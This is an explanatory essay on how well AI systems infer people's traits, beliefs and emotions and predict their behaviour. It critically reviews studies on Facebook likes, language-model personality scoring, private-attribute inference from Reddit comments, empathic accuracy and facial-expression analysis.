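# How far AI can infer what people think and predict what they do

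## What counts as inferring a mental state, and how success is measured

People routinely attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others, and use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Researchers now build computer systems that try to do parts of the same thing. Some estimate a person's traits from online records, some label emotions in faces and voices, and some predict choices in experiments or answer written questions about what a character in a story believes.

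Some people conclude that machines will come to read us better than we read one another. Their argument has three steps:

1. Machines can infer people's mental states and predict their choices from data.
2. Machines process information faster than people, so they will do this better than people do.
3. A machine that reads people better than people do has an advantage over any human opponent.

Chess is the natural model for this reasoning. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, an editorial in a psychiatry journal, Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) attributed machines' superiority at strategic games partly to their "crushing advantage in terms of processing speed". They did not extend the point to minds. They thought that AI had mostly dealt with "cold" cognition, such as extracting information from data, and had yet to cope with "hot" cognition, the social and emotional kind that includes theory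 of mind. Inferring beliefs differs from chess because nobody can see another person's beliefs, whereas both players can see the whole board.

Each step also needs its own kind of evidence. An accurate program is enough to support the claim that machines can infer and predict. The claim about speed requires comparing the machine with people on the same task, with the same information, and some reason to think speed explains the difference. The claim about opponents requires testing the machine against someone who can notice what it is doing and respond.

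### Reading a mind and predicting an act

Mental-state inference means estimating what a person believes, wants, feels or intends from observable data. Behaviour prediction means estimating what the person will do, with or without estimating their mental state. Either can succeed without the other. If a railway company's records show that a passenger goes through the ticket barrier at about 8.10 every weekday, a program can use them to predict her next weekday journey very well without estimating why she is travelling or how she feels about it. Conversely, a friend might correctly infer that she is evenly torn between two job offers, but be able to predict which one she will accept no better than chance.

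Cuzzolin and colleagues argue that inferring mental states is necessary even when the only goal is prediction. In their example, a self-driving car is passing children on their way to school when the children spot an ice cream van across the road and run towards it. A system that only extrapolates past motion could not anticipate this, whereas a human driver who sees the van and the children can guess what is coming. Cuzzolin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models that used only surface cues predicted less accurately than models with a theory of mind. However, a neural network described in 2018 learned from raw examples to recognise other agents' false beliefs. It needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby, who would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to receive as many by that age. The need for so many samples becomes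 less of an obstacle as data and computing power grow.

The more recent *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the main benefit of representing mental states may be the ability to test how a change in belief would affect behavior, rather than greater accuracy. The researchers simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places, each with fixed tastes and fixed beliefs about which places were open. They trained one network to estimate a walker's desires and beliefs, then predict the destination from those estimates and the path so far. A comparison network received the same training on desires and beliefs but did not have to base its prediction on its estimates. The two performed about equally well, but only the first let the researchers edit a belief directly. When they marked a place as closed in the walker's estimated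 beliefs, the network lowered the probability that the walker would go there, though the researchers acknowledge that the effect was not simple. A record of past visits cannot show what someone would do if they believed something else, which is what a person planning a bluff needs to know.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, likewise treats explaining why people act as the most important reason to give machines a theory of mind. He hopes such a theory will also help in rare situations, where there is little data, but says how it could is an open question if the theory comes from observation.

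Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "He knows that I am bluffing" attributes one mental state, and is first-order theory of mind. "She thinks that he knows that I am bluffing" puts that attribution inside another, so it is second-order, and each further level of nesting adds an order. Psychologists call anything above first-order higher-order theory of mind. It matters in contests, because my best move may depend on what you expect me to do.

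The usual first-order test relies on a false belief. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes a story given to some participants, in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Asked where Vicki will look, someone who answers from their own knowledge says red, while someone who attributes a belief to Vicki says blue. If nobody had moved the violin, both would say blue, and the test could not distinguish between them.

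### Working back from actions to goals and beliefs

Inverse planning starts from an action and infers the goals and beliefs that would best explain it, usually by Bayes' rule. It reverses planning, which goes from goals and beliefs to actions.

$$P(\text{goal, belief} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal, belief}) \times P(\text{goal, belief})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of a given goal and belief before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would take the action. Multiplying the two for every candidate explanation and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation after seeing the action.

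Someone walks past a near café and goes to a far one. If you have no idea beforehand which she prefers, each preference gets a prior of 0.5. If she prefers the far café, the chance that she walks past the near one is 0.9. If she prefers the near café, the chance is only 0.2 (she might be meeting somebody or want the exercise). Multiplying each chance by its prior gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The posterior probability that she prefers the far café is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

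That figure holds only if she believes the near café is open. Suppose there is an even chance that she thinks it is closed, regardless of her tastes. That belief would explain the walk as well as a dislike of the café's coffee does, so the likelihood is again 0.9.

| She prefers | She believes the near café is | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the far café | open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
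| the far café | closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| the near café | open | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| the near café | closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 |

The probability that she prefers the far café drops from 0.82 to 0.62. The walk alone cannot show whether she went because of a desire (she likes the far café) or a belief (she likes the near one but thinks it is shut), because both explanations make the walk equally likely. Each explanation starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.31. Changing the prior changes these totals. If only one person in ten would think the near café closed, the probability that she prefers the far one rises to 0.77, but the walk still leaves the ratio between the two explanations unchanged.

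More observations can help. If she went to the near café every morning until last week, it becomes plausible that she believes it has closed. Doering and colleagues built this cue into their network, which compares a walker's long-run habits with recent trips. It works in their simulation partly because the simulated walkers' tastes never change, whereas a real customer may have stopped going because she got bored with the coffee.

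A deeper problem lies in the likelihood, which is a theory of how people act on what they want. For a comparison model, Doering and colleagues used a common version of that theory, in which a walker heading for a goal g moves at each step to a neighbouring point v with probability proportional to exp(−β × distance from v to g). When β is large, the walker nearly always takes the shortest route. When β is zero, she moves at random, and her steps carry no information about where she wants to go. Simulated walkers follow a rule roughly like this because the researchers programmed them to, but real people deviate from simple models of rationality in consistent ways.

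Cuzzolin and colleagues point to a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who assumes no particular theory cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. For example, a woman's walk to the far café fits both a preference for that café and sensible action, and a preference for the near one and a reliable habit of doing the opposite of what she wants. Favouring simpler explanations, as in Occam's razor, does not solve the problem, and neither does more data or a more powerful learning system.

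The proof counts against expecting processing power alone to reveal what people want, but I would not push this too far, because people face the same limit. They manage by assuming that others are roughly sensible and roughly like themselves, and a programmer can give a machine the same assumptions. The proof also leaves much behaviour prediction unaffected, because explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well make the same predictions as long as circumstances stay the same. Their predictions differ when something changes, for instance when the near café puts up a large "open" sign.

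### Measures of success

You can check a prediction of behaviour by waiting to see what the person does, but an inferred mental state is harder to check. In a simulation, researchers know the truth because they wrote it. With real people, they have to use a stand-in for the truth, either the person's own report or the opinion of observers. Cuzzolin and colleagues suggested comparing a machine's attributions with human guesses, but a machine could then score perfectly by copying human mistakes. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people are often mistaken about why they did something. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that reports of conscious beliefs and attitudes are consistently the best predictors of behaviour.

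A score means little unless it comes from held-out data, the cases that researchers keep out of training. Suppose they have 1,000 answers and train a program on 800 of them. A program that only stored those 800 would get every one right but might be useless on the other 200. The difficulty of the test also depends on what researchers hold out. New answers from people already in the training data are usually easier to predict than answers from new people, and answers in a new kind of situation are usually harder still.

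A baseline is the score of a trivial rule. If 70 of 100 answers are "like" and 30 are "dislike", a rule that always predicts "like" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the people who answered. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating the share of each answer that was predicted correctly, then averaging those shares. The trivial rule gets 100% of the likes and 0% of the dislikes right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A program that correctly predicts 49 of the 70 likes and 21 of the 30 dislikes has the same plain accuracy of 70%, but its balanced accuracy is also 70% because it can partly distinguish likes from dislikes.

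For ratings on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the predictions rise and fall in perfect proportion to the truth, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. A constant error does not change the correlation. If a woman rates five films 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and her husband predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 2 points too high.

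Finally, people's inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a man answered the same yes-or-no question ten times, with no memory of his earlier answers, and said "yes" eight times. The best available prediction is "yes", which is right 80% of the time. This maximum is called the noise ceiling, and a program that scores 72% has reached nine-tenths of it. In practice, researchers may have only two sittings to compare. This man's answers at two sittings would agree 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so using that figure as the ceiling would set it too low and overstate how close the program comes to the best possible score.

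Doering and colleagues used most of these methods in one study. Their trivial rule ranked places by how often the simulated walker had gone there before. For an approximate upper limit, they used an inverse planner whose assumptions closely matched how the walkers moved. Nobody can build such a planner for real people, because nobody knows the process that generates their behaviour.

### How well people read one another

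To test the claim that machines will do better than people, researchers need a human score for comparison. The best-known attempt to produce one is a test of "empathic accuracy" that the psychologist William Ickes developed in the 1990s. Two people have a conversation while a camera records them. One of them, the target, watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other, the perceiver, watches the same recording with the same stops and writes down a guess at each. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) describes a second version in which the perceiver was not part of the conversation and only sees the video, which lets researchers give many perceivers the same target.

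Judges then compare each guess with the target's own report. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* describes a scoring scheme in which a guess earns 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The final score is the percentage of possible points. In a 2011 interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes gave typical scores of about 5% for the baseline, about 20% for strangers, about 30% for close friends, and the same or slightly more for married couples. Hardly anybody seems to get above 60%. Utne Reader's *Read Minds Better* cites an estimate of up to 35% for married couples. But in the couples study, men averaged only 20.33% on their partners' thoughts, so married people don't always do better than Ickes's figure for strangers.

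These percentages are shares of the available points. With ten thoughts there are 20 points, so a score of 20% is four points. That could be two exact guesses and eight misses, or four guesses that were close but not exact and six misses. Utne Reader's description of strangers as guessing accurately about 20 percent of the time is therefore not quite right.

Schroeder and colleagues name three well-supported aids to accuracy: knowing the target, having accurate general knowledge about people like the target, and using what the target says. Words matter more than most people expect. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which perceivers who only heard the target did about as well as those who also saw the video, and those who only read a transcript did better than those who watched the video without the words. In Hodges and Kezer's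 own experiment, 326 white American students guessed the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews. Students whose guesses stuck closer to what the man was saying were more accurate. To the researchers' surprise, students whose guesses were more stereotypical were also more accurate. Hodges and Kezer suspect that the students' stereotypes were less negative than expected.

Typical scores also understate what people can do. Klein and Hodges found in *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy* that paying students for accuracy improved both men's and women's scores. A machine that outscores unpaid undergraduates may therefore be outscoring people who weren't trying very hard.

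"Reading people" is also not a single skill. An alternative to Ickes's test has perceivers turn a dial to show how good or bad they think the target feels from moment to moment, and scores them by how well the dial tracks the target's own ratings. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, know of one study that gave people both tests, and the scores were uncorrelated. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, found that weak relationship in 101 participants. In *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System*, 24 people identified a partner's intentions about 91% of the time and a stranger's about 89%. These scores are about four times those of Ickes's strangers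 because the task was different and much easier. For the same reason, a machine's 80% on one test and a person's 30% on another don't show, on their own, how the two compare.

The 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues are probably the most useful for judging the claim about speed. They tested the common advice to put yourself in other people's shoes to understand them. About two-thirds of the 336 people in a preliminary survey expected this to improve accuracy. In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to judge strangers' emotions from faces, eyes and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. Participants told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so, but were slightly less accurate than those given no special instructions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation overall. This difference was not reliable from one experiment to the next,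 so it is safer to conclude that perspective taking did not help. In one of these experiments, the researchers told another group to think especially hard, and that did not improve accuracy either.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some used whatever strategy they liked, some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it themselves, and some first spent five minutes asking their partner about the questions.

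| Instruction | Exact hits out of 20 | Correlation with true answers | Hits they thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use any strategy | 4.90 | 0.50 | 12.60 |
| Imagine the partner's day | 3.95 | 0.39 | 13.48 |
| Ask the partner about all 20 | 8.60 | 0.81 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about 2.8 right on this kind of test, according to The World (2015), so couples who had been together for an average of ten years beat chance by about two correct predictions. A tougher baseline is for people to predict that their spouse will answer as they would. Eyal and colleagues mention a 1987 study in which married people would have been more accurate if they had done this every time.

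Asking did far better than imagining, as expected when the questions people ask are the ones in the test. Couples who could ask about only half of the questions improved on that half and not on the other. The researchers had picked questions whose answers were largely unrelated, though, and with related questions some of the benefit would presumably have spread. In all of these conditions, new information raised accuracy and extra effort spent on the old information did not. This is evidence against the claim that faster processing will make machines better at reading people, but it doesn't refute it, since a person who thinks hard for five minutes is a poor stand-in for a machine that can compare one customer with millions of others. Still, when a program outperforms a spouse, the first thing to check is whether it had information that the spouse did not.

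## Inferring traits, feelings and beliefs from text and online records

Researchers had been inferring simpler facts about people from their online traces for years before the best-known contest between a program and a spouse, which used Facebook records. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes one team that inferred bloggers' age and gender from the style of 71,000 blogs, and another that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. According to *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, personality researchers call such traces "behavioural residue" because people leave them without meaning to describe themselves.

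The Facebook researchers added personality, measured on the "Big Five" traits of openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Psychologists usually measure these traits with a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements describe them.

### Facebook likes

Facebook users can "like" the page of a band, a film or a hobby. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted private traits from the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, who also supplied demographic profiles and took psychological tests. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality judgments made by a similar method with those of people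 who knew the volunteers.

Both teams started with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each page. A cell holds 1 if the person liked the page and 0 otherwise. The program then learns a weight for each page and adds up the weights of the pages a person liked:

$$\text{predicted score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here each x is the 1 or 0 for one page, and each b is that page's weight. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a press release about the 2015 study, liking "Salvador Dali" or "meditation" was associated with high openness. If the starting value is 50 and those pages have weights of 2 and 1.5 (invented numbers), someone who likes only those two pages gets an openness score of 53.5.

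With thousands of pages, a program can easily learn accidents. If the three shyest people in the data all happen to like the same bakery, the program may treat the bakery as a sign of shyness. Kosinski and colleagues reduced this risk by first condensing the columns into a smaller number of dimensions, each combining pages that the same people tend to like. Youyou and colleagues used LASSO regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

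$$\sum_i (\text{true score}_i - \text{predicted score}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

The first sum is the prediction error over all the people. The second is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets its strength. A page gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most uninformative pages end up with a weight of exactly zero. To test the program on people it had not learned from, the researchers divided the volunteers into ten groups, learned the weights from nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group.

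Kosinski and colleagues reported that their model could distinguish gay from straight men in 88% of cases, Black from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These percentages are easy to misread because they come from a test on pairs. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model scores the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. Finding the members of a small group in a crowd is much harder. An accuracy of 88% on pairs is roughly equivalent to flagging 80% of the people who have an attribute and 20% of those who don't. If 50 people in 1,000 have the attribute, a program with those rates flags 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly, so more than four in five of those flagged don't have it.

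Personality was harder to predict. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the correlations for the five traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. For openness, the correlation was close to the one between people's scores when they take a standard test twice, which is one way to estimate the noise ceiling. Income was about as predictable as the easiest of these traits. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding demographic facts raised it to at most 0.49.

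### The comparison with friends and spouses

Youyou and colleagues studied 86,220 volunteers who each answered 100 questions about their own personality. Volunteers could also invite friends and relatives to rate them on 10 questions; 17,622 volunteers had one such rating and 14,410 had two. A computer program's scores correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the ratings from friends and relatives.

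The program's accuracy depended on how many likes it had:

| Human judge | Likes the program needed to be more accurate |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 likes at the time. By these figures, the program would judge a typical user better than their mother would, but not quite as well as their husband or wife. The table also suggests that the program's accuracy depended on the amount of data rather than on speed, since it processed information just as fast with 10 likes as with 300 but overtook the closer judges only when it had more likes. Kosinski said machines have an advantage because they can store vast amounts of information and analyse it without giving too much weight to one or two examples.

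The comparison was not quite even, though. A 10-question rating is less precise than a 100-question one, and imprecision lowers a correlation, so friends will look less accurate than they are unless the analysis corrects for this. The program was also trained on tens of thousands of completed questionnaires, so it could learn how people with certain likes tend to describe themselves, while the friends had no such training. And the program applied one standard to everybody, whereas each volunteer was rated by a different friend. If Anna's friend tends to give high ratings and Ben's tends to give low ones, Anna may score above Ben on agreeableness even if each friend knows the volunteer perfectly well.

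Still, Youyou and colleagues had some evidence that does not depend on matching the questionnaire. The program's personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and they predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores. Part of this advantage may come from the likes themselves. Liking a politician's page reveals something about a person's politics, and a "personality" score based on likes can reflect that information too.

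Later results on personality were mostly weaker. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, pooled studies that predicted the Big Five from social media and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The 0.56 in the contest with friends is therefore high for this kind of work.

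### Language models as judges of personality

Language models can judge people without first needing questionnaires from thousands of others, as the Facebook programs did. Researchers give the model a person's writing and ask for a score, a procedure called zero-shot because the model gets no examples of the task. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, estimated the Big Five from people's Facebook status updates this way, their scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average. Programs that researchers had trained for the purpose were about as accurate. On several traits, the models were more accurate for women and for younger people.

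Heinrich Peters, Sandra Matz and a colleague later had a GPT-4 chatbot talk to people, instead of relying on whatever they happened to post in status updates. *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026) says this work beat earlier trained programs. The average correlation was about 0.44 when the chatbot's instructions were to draw out information relevant to personality, but about 0.22 when they put more weight on natural conversation. This fits the experiment by Eyal and colleagues, in which couples did far better when they could ask their partner questions.

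The most prominent recent claim comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Seven commercial language models scored people on the Big Five personality traits, using transcripts of them saying whatever was on their mind or keeping short video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as "established benchmarks" do, or better, and the average of all seven models' scores agreed best.

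More than 160 people took part in the study by Wright and colleagues, according to the University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. The university claims there that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family did, but later acknowledges that the study did not compare the models with friends or family. The second statement is the accurate one. Wright and colleagues compared their models' correlations with benchmarks such as "self–other agreement", the typical correlation between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them. They did not ask the participants' own friends to rate them. The models may well be as good as a friend, but the study can't establish this, because people who talk to a camera for a study may be easier or harder to judge than the people in earlier research.

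The same problem affects another of the benchmarks, the comparison with specially trained programs. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the opposite result. In its large sample of written answers, agreement with self-reports rose as the researchers customised their models more closely to the task, and zero-shot language models did worst.

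### Feelings from one day to the next

A personality score describes how someone usually is, but an opponent, a negotiator or a worried friend more often wants to know how the person feels now. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, tested both in 108 people from the diary study. Each day the participants spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event, what they did and how they felt. They also rated themselves on 81 statements about the past 24 hours, such as "I worried about being abandoned". Diary entries averaged 120 words, and participants recorded about 15 each.

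Six language models scored each transcribed entry from 0 to 100 on five kinds of psychological trouble: negative emotion, withdrawal from others, impulsiveness, hostility and excessive self-control. The researchers told the models to answer as if they were the participant and to judge from context how strongly the participant felt or showed each problem. They then averaged the six models' scores.

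The models were better at identifying which people were generally worse off (an average correlation of 0.42 with self-reports) than at identifying when someone was having a worse day than usual for that person (0.28). They did best on negative emotion, with correlations of 0.61 between people and 0.43 from day to day.

The gap makes sense because a model can use fifteen entries to estimate whether Anna worries more than Ben, and its mistakes partly cancel out. To estimate whether Anna is more worried today than she was yesterday, it has only one minute of speech about one event. If she talked about her sister's wedding, she may not have mentioned what was worrying her. An opponent who wants to know her state of mind at a particular moment faces the same difficulty.

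### Private facts that people did not mean to reveal

Language models can also infer facts that a writer never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". The commuter doesn't name a city, but a language model can infer that it is Melbourne, which drivers associate with this manoeuvre at junctions.

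Researchers collected the comments of 520 people on Reddit, a discussion site, and asked language models to infer eight attributes, including location, income, occupation and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and were 240 times faster.

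This is a very clear example of the speed advantage, but it is weaker evidence that machines infer people's attributes more accurately than humans do. The answers counted as correct came from human labellers, who read the comments and worked out the attributes themselves, with the help of web searches. A model that correctly inferred something the labellers got wrong would be marked down, so the test can show that a model comes close to careful human readers but not that it surpasses them. The researchers couldn't score cases where the labellers weren't confident of any answer, which probably excluded many of the hardest ones.

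A stalker or an advertiser could always have paid someone to read through a person's comments, but the cost protected nearly everyone. AI weakens that protection even if it infers only what a human reader could. Such inferences are weak evidence, though, that machines have deeper insight into people. Working out that someone lives in Melbourne takes knowledge of traffic rules, and it reveals very little about what that person wants or expects.

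### Predicting beliefs from other beliefs

People's opinions are correlated, even on topics that have little to do with one another. For example, you can guess someone's views on taxes fairly well from their views on gun control and abortion. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models for modelling human beliefs*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used these correlations to predict opinions on thousands of topics.

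Their data came from a debating website where users took sides on one another's questions. The researchers turned each choice into a statement of belief, then used a language model to convert each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map. An ordinary embedding puts statements with similar meanings near one another, so it can place "abortion should be legal" close to "abortion should be illegal" because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The researchers therefore trained the model further to move beliefs held by the same people closer together and other beliefs apart.

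To predict a new opinion, the program averages the positions of the beliefs a person is known to hold, then checks which answer to the new question lies closer. A map with two dimensions is enough to show how this works, although real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose a woman holds three beliefs, at (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). Their average is (2, 2). On a new question, "agree" lies at (3, 3) and "disagree" at (0, −1). The distances are:

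$$\sqrt{(3-2)^2 + (3-2)^2} \approx 1.4 \qquad \sqrt{(0-2)^2 + (-1-2)^2} \approx 3.6$$

The program predicts that she will agree. If both answers were about equally far away, the distances would give little basis for predicting either one. Lee and colleagues found that people tended to adopt the nearer belief. The researchers also treat the distance to a new belief as an estimate of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash.

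The method shows which beliefs tend to occur together, but not why. A libertarian might oppose a war because it raises taxes, and a socialist because it enriches arms companies. If the government then paid for the war by selling weapons instead, only the libertarian would lose a reason to object, but a map of which opinions occur together doesn't include that difference. People who argue on a debating website may also have more consistent opinions than most people.

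These beliefs also differ from the ones that matter in a contest. An opinion about gun control lasts for years and thousands of people share it, so a program can learn from them. A poker player's belief that her opponent is bluffing may last ten seconds, and it depends on what has just happened at the table. A program can't learn that belief in the same way, because there is no data on what people with her other beliefs thought about that hand.

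### What a correlation with self-report is worth

In most of this work on personality, success means agreement with a questionnaire that people filled in about themselves. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in those answers that the predictions account for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore accounts for 25%, and leaves 75% to everything else. Another way to read it is to ask how often a judge would put two randomly chosen people in the right order. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the answer is

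$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Pure guessing has a correlation of 0 and gets half the pairs right.

| Source of the judgement | Correlation | Share of variation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Language models reading status updates | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Language models reading two weeks or more of diaries | 0.42 | 18% | 64% |
| Facebook friends | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |
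| Program using Facebook likes | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |

The studies involved different people, and the diary figure is for psychological trouble, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. The word-count figure comes from a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people, described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026). The programs in the meta-analysis counted words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language, without considering context. Language models' use of context probably explains much of their advantage.

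The last column shows that the program's well-known advantage over friends is small. Out of 100 pairs of people, the program would put about three more in the right order than the friends would.

Predictions about one person remain very uncertain. Suppose a trait has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about 95% of people score between 30 and 70. A program whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real scores predicts 55 for a particular job applicant. About 95% of people who get that prediction will score between 38 and 72. An employer who rejects applicants based on such predictions will wrongly reject many people. An advertiser who uses them to choose which of two adverts to show each of a million people may not mind the errors, because a small improvement in the average response is enough to make money.

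A mistaken self-report can also make a program look accurate. Suppose a man bullies his junior colleagues but thinks of himself as kind and generous. He rates himself as highly agreeable on a questionnaire, likes the pages of several charities, and describes himself in his diary as patient with difficult people. A program that rates him as highly agreeable will match his questionnaire. His colleagues would rate him lower, so a study that uses the questionnaire as its standard will count them as less accurate than the program. Language models that read people's own accounts of their day are especially prone to this problem, because their diaries and questionnaire answers both reflect how people see themselves.

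The remedy is to check the inferences against another source. Ringwald and colleagues compared them with interviews that trainee clinical psychologists had carried out before the diaries began. For every kind of trouble, the language models' scores were related to the interviewers' findings. That is reassuring, although interviewers also rely heavily on what people tell them. The outcomes in the study by Youyou and colleagues provide another check. The best check would be to record what people do afterwards, preferably in a situation where their descriptions of themselves and their colleagues' opinions of them lead to different predictions.

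### A claim of 90% accuracy

Companies already make much stronger claims for the products they sell. In November 2026 millionways, a New York startup, launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". According to MoveTheNeedle.news, customers can give it interview transcripts, emails or chats, and it assesses 50 traits and simulates how the person might respond in different situations. The company reports 90% predictive accuracy. It says its research involved more than 7,000 participants and that it checked the model against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour.

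The 90% figure means little unless we know what the model predicted. One suggested use is to flag customer complaints that are likely to escalate. If only 10 in 100 complaints escalate, a model that always predicts no escalation is right 90% of the time. An accuracy of 90% would be remarkable for a choice between two equally common answers, and even more so for a choice among ten. If the figure refers to agreement with psychological assessments, it may reflect how people describe themselves more than what they do.

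The company's other claims don't settle the matter. At the launch it said Thorsten-4 predicts intent, but on its research page it says Thorsten does not infer intent. It also cites a 37% return for a trading strategy based on the model's analysis of earnings calls, but that return came from testing and doesn't subtract trading costs. The company disclosed no return from live trading.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, a proper test would require the company to define in advance the behaviour it is predicting, try the model on new people, and publish its mistakes and the baseline. In hiring, an employer would record a prediction of how each candidate will handle disagreements at work, then check several months later how the people it hired actually handle them. It could not check its predictions about candidates it would otherwise reject unless it hired some of them regardless of their scores.

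## Inferring mental states from faces, voices and brain recordings

Programs that analyze diaries and online posts depend on what people choose to write about themselves. Faces, voices and brain activity might provide information that people don't choose to share, because people have less control over them than over their words. For example, a man who describes himself as patient may still scowl at a junior colleague.

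### What a scowl or a smile reveals

Software that reads emotions from faces usually relies on the assumption that each basic emotion has its own facial expression and can be recognised from it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues call this the "common view". At the time, Microsoft was selling software that it said could detect anger, contempt, fear and other emotions from video, and the FBI had trained agents to look for the same facial expressions.

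The common view requires that people usually make the expression when they feel the emotion and rarely make it otherwise. The first part is mostly false. In 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, and the averages for particular emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the kind of smile that supposedly shows real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy he said he was.

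The second requirement is harder to judge, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Suppose a woman is angry during 10% of her meetings and scowls in 25% of those. If she also scowls in 5% of the other meetings (perhaps she scowls when she concentrates), the probability that she is angry when she scowls is

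$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.36$$

If she scowls in only 1% of the other meetings, the probability is 0.74. Software can't determine whether her scowl probably means anger without data showing which rate applies to her.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies again and concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The average effect was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. A reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same analyses, partly because the effects are larger than 76% of those in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It also argues that including more of the relevant studies would have made the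 effects larger. Much of the dispute is about the word "reliably", because an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be too small to tell you what one person is feeling.

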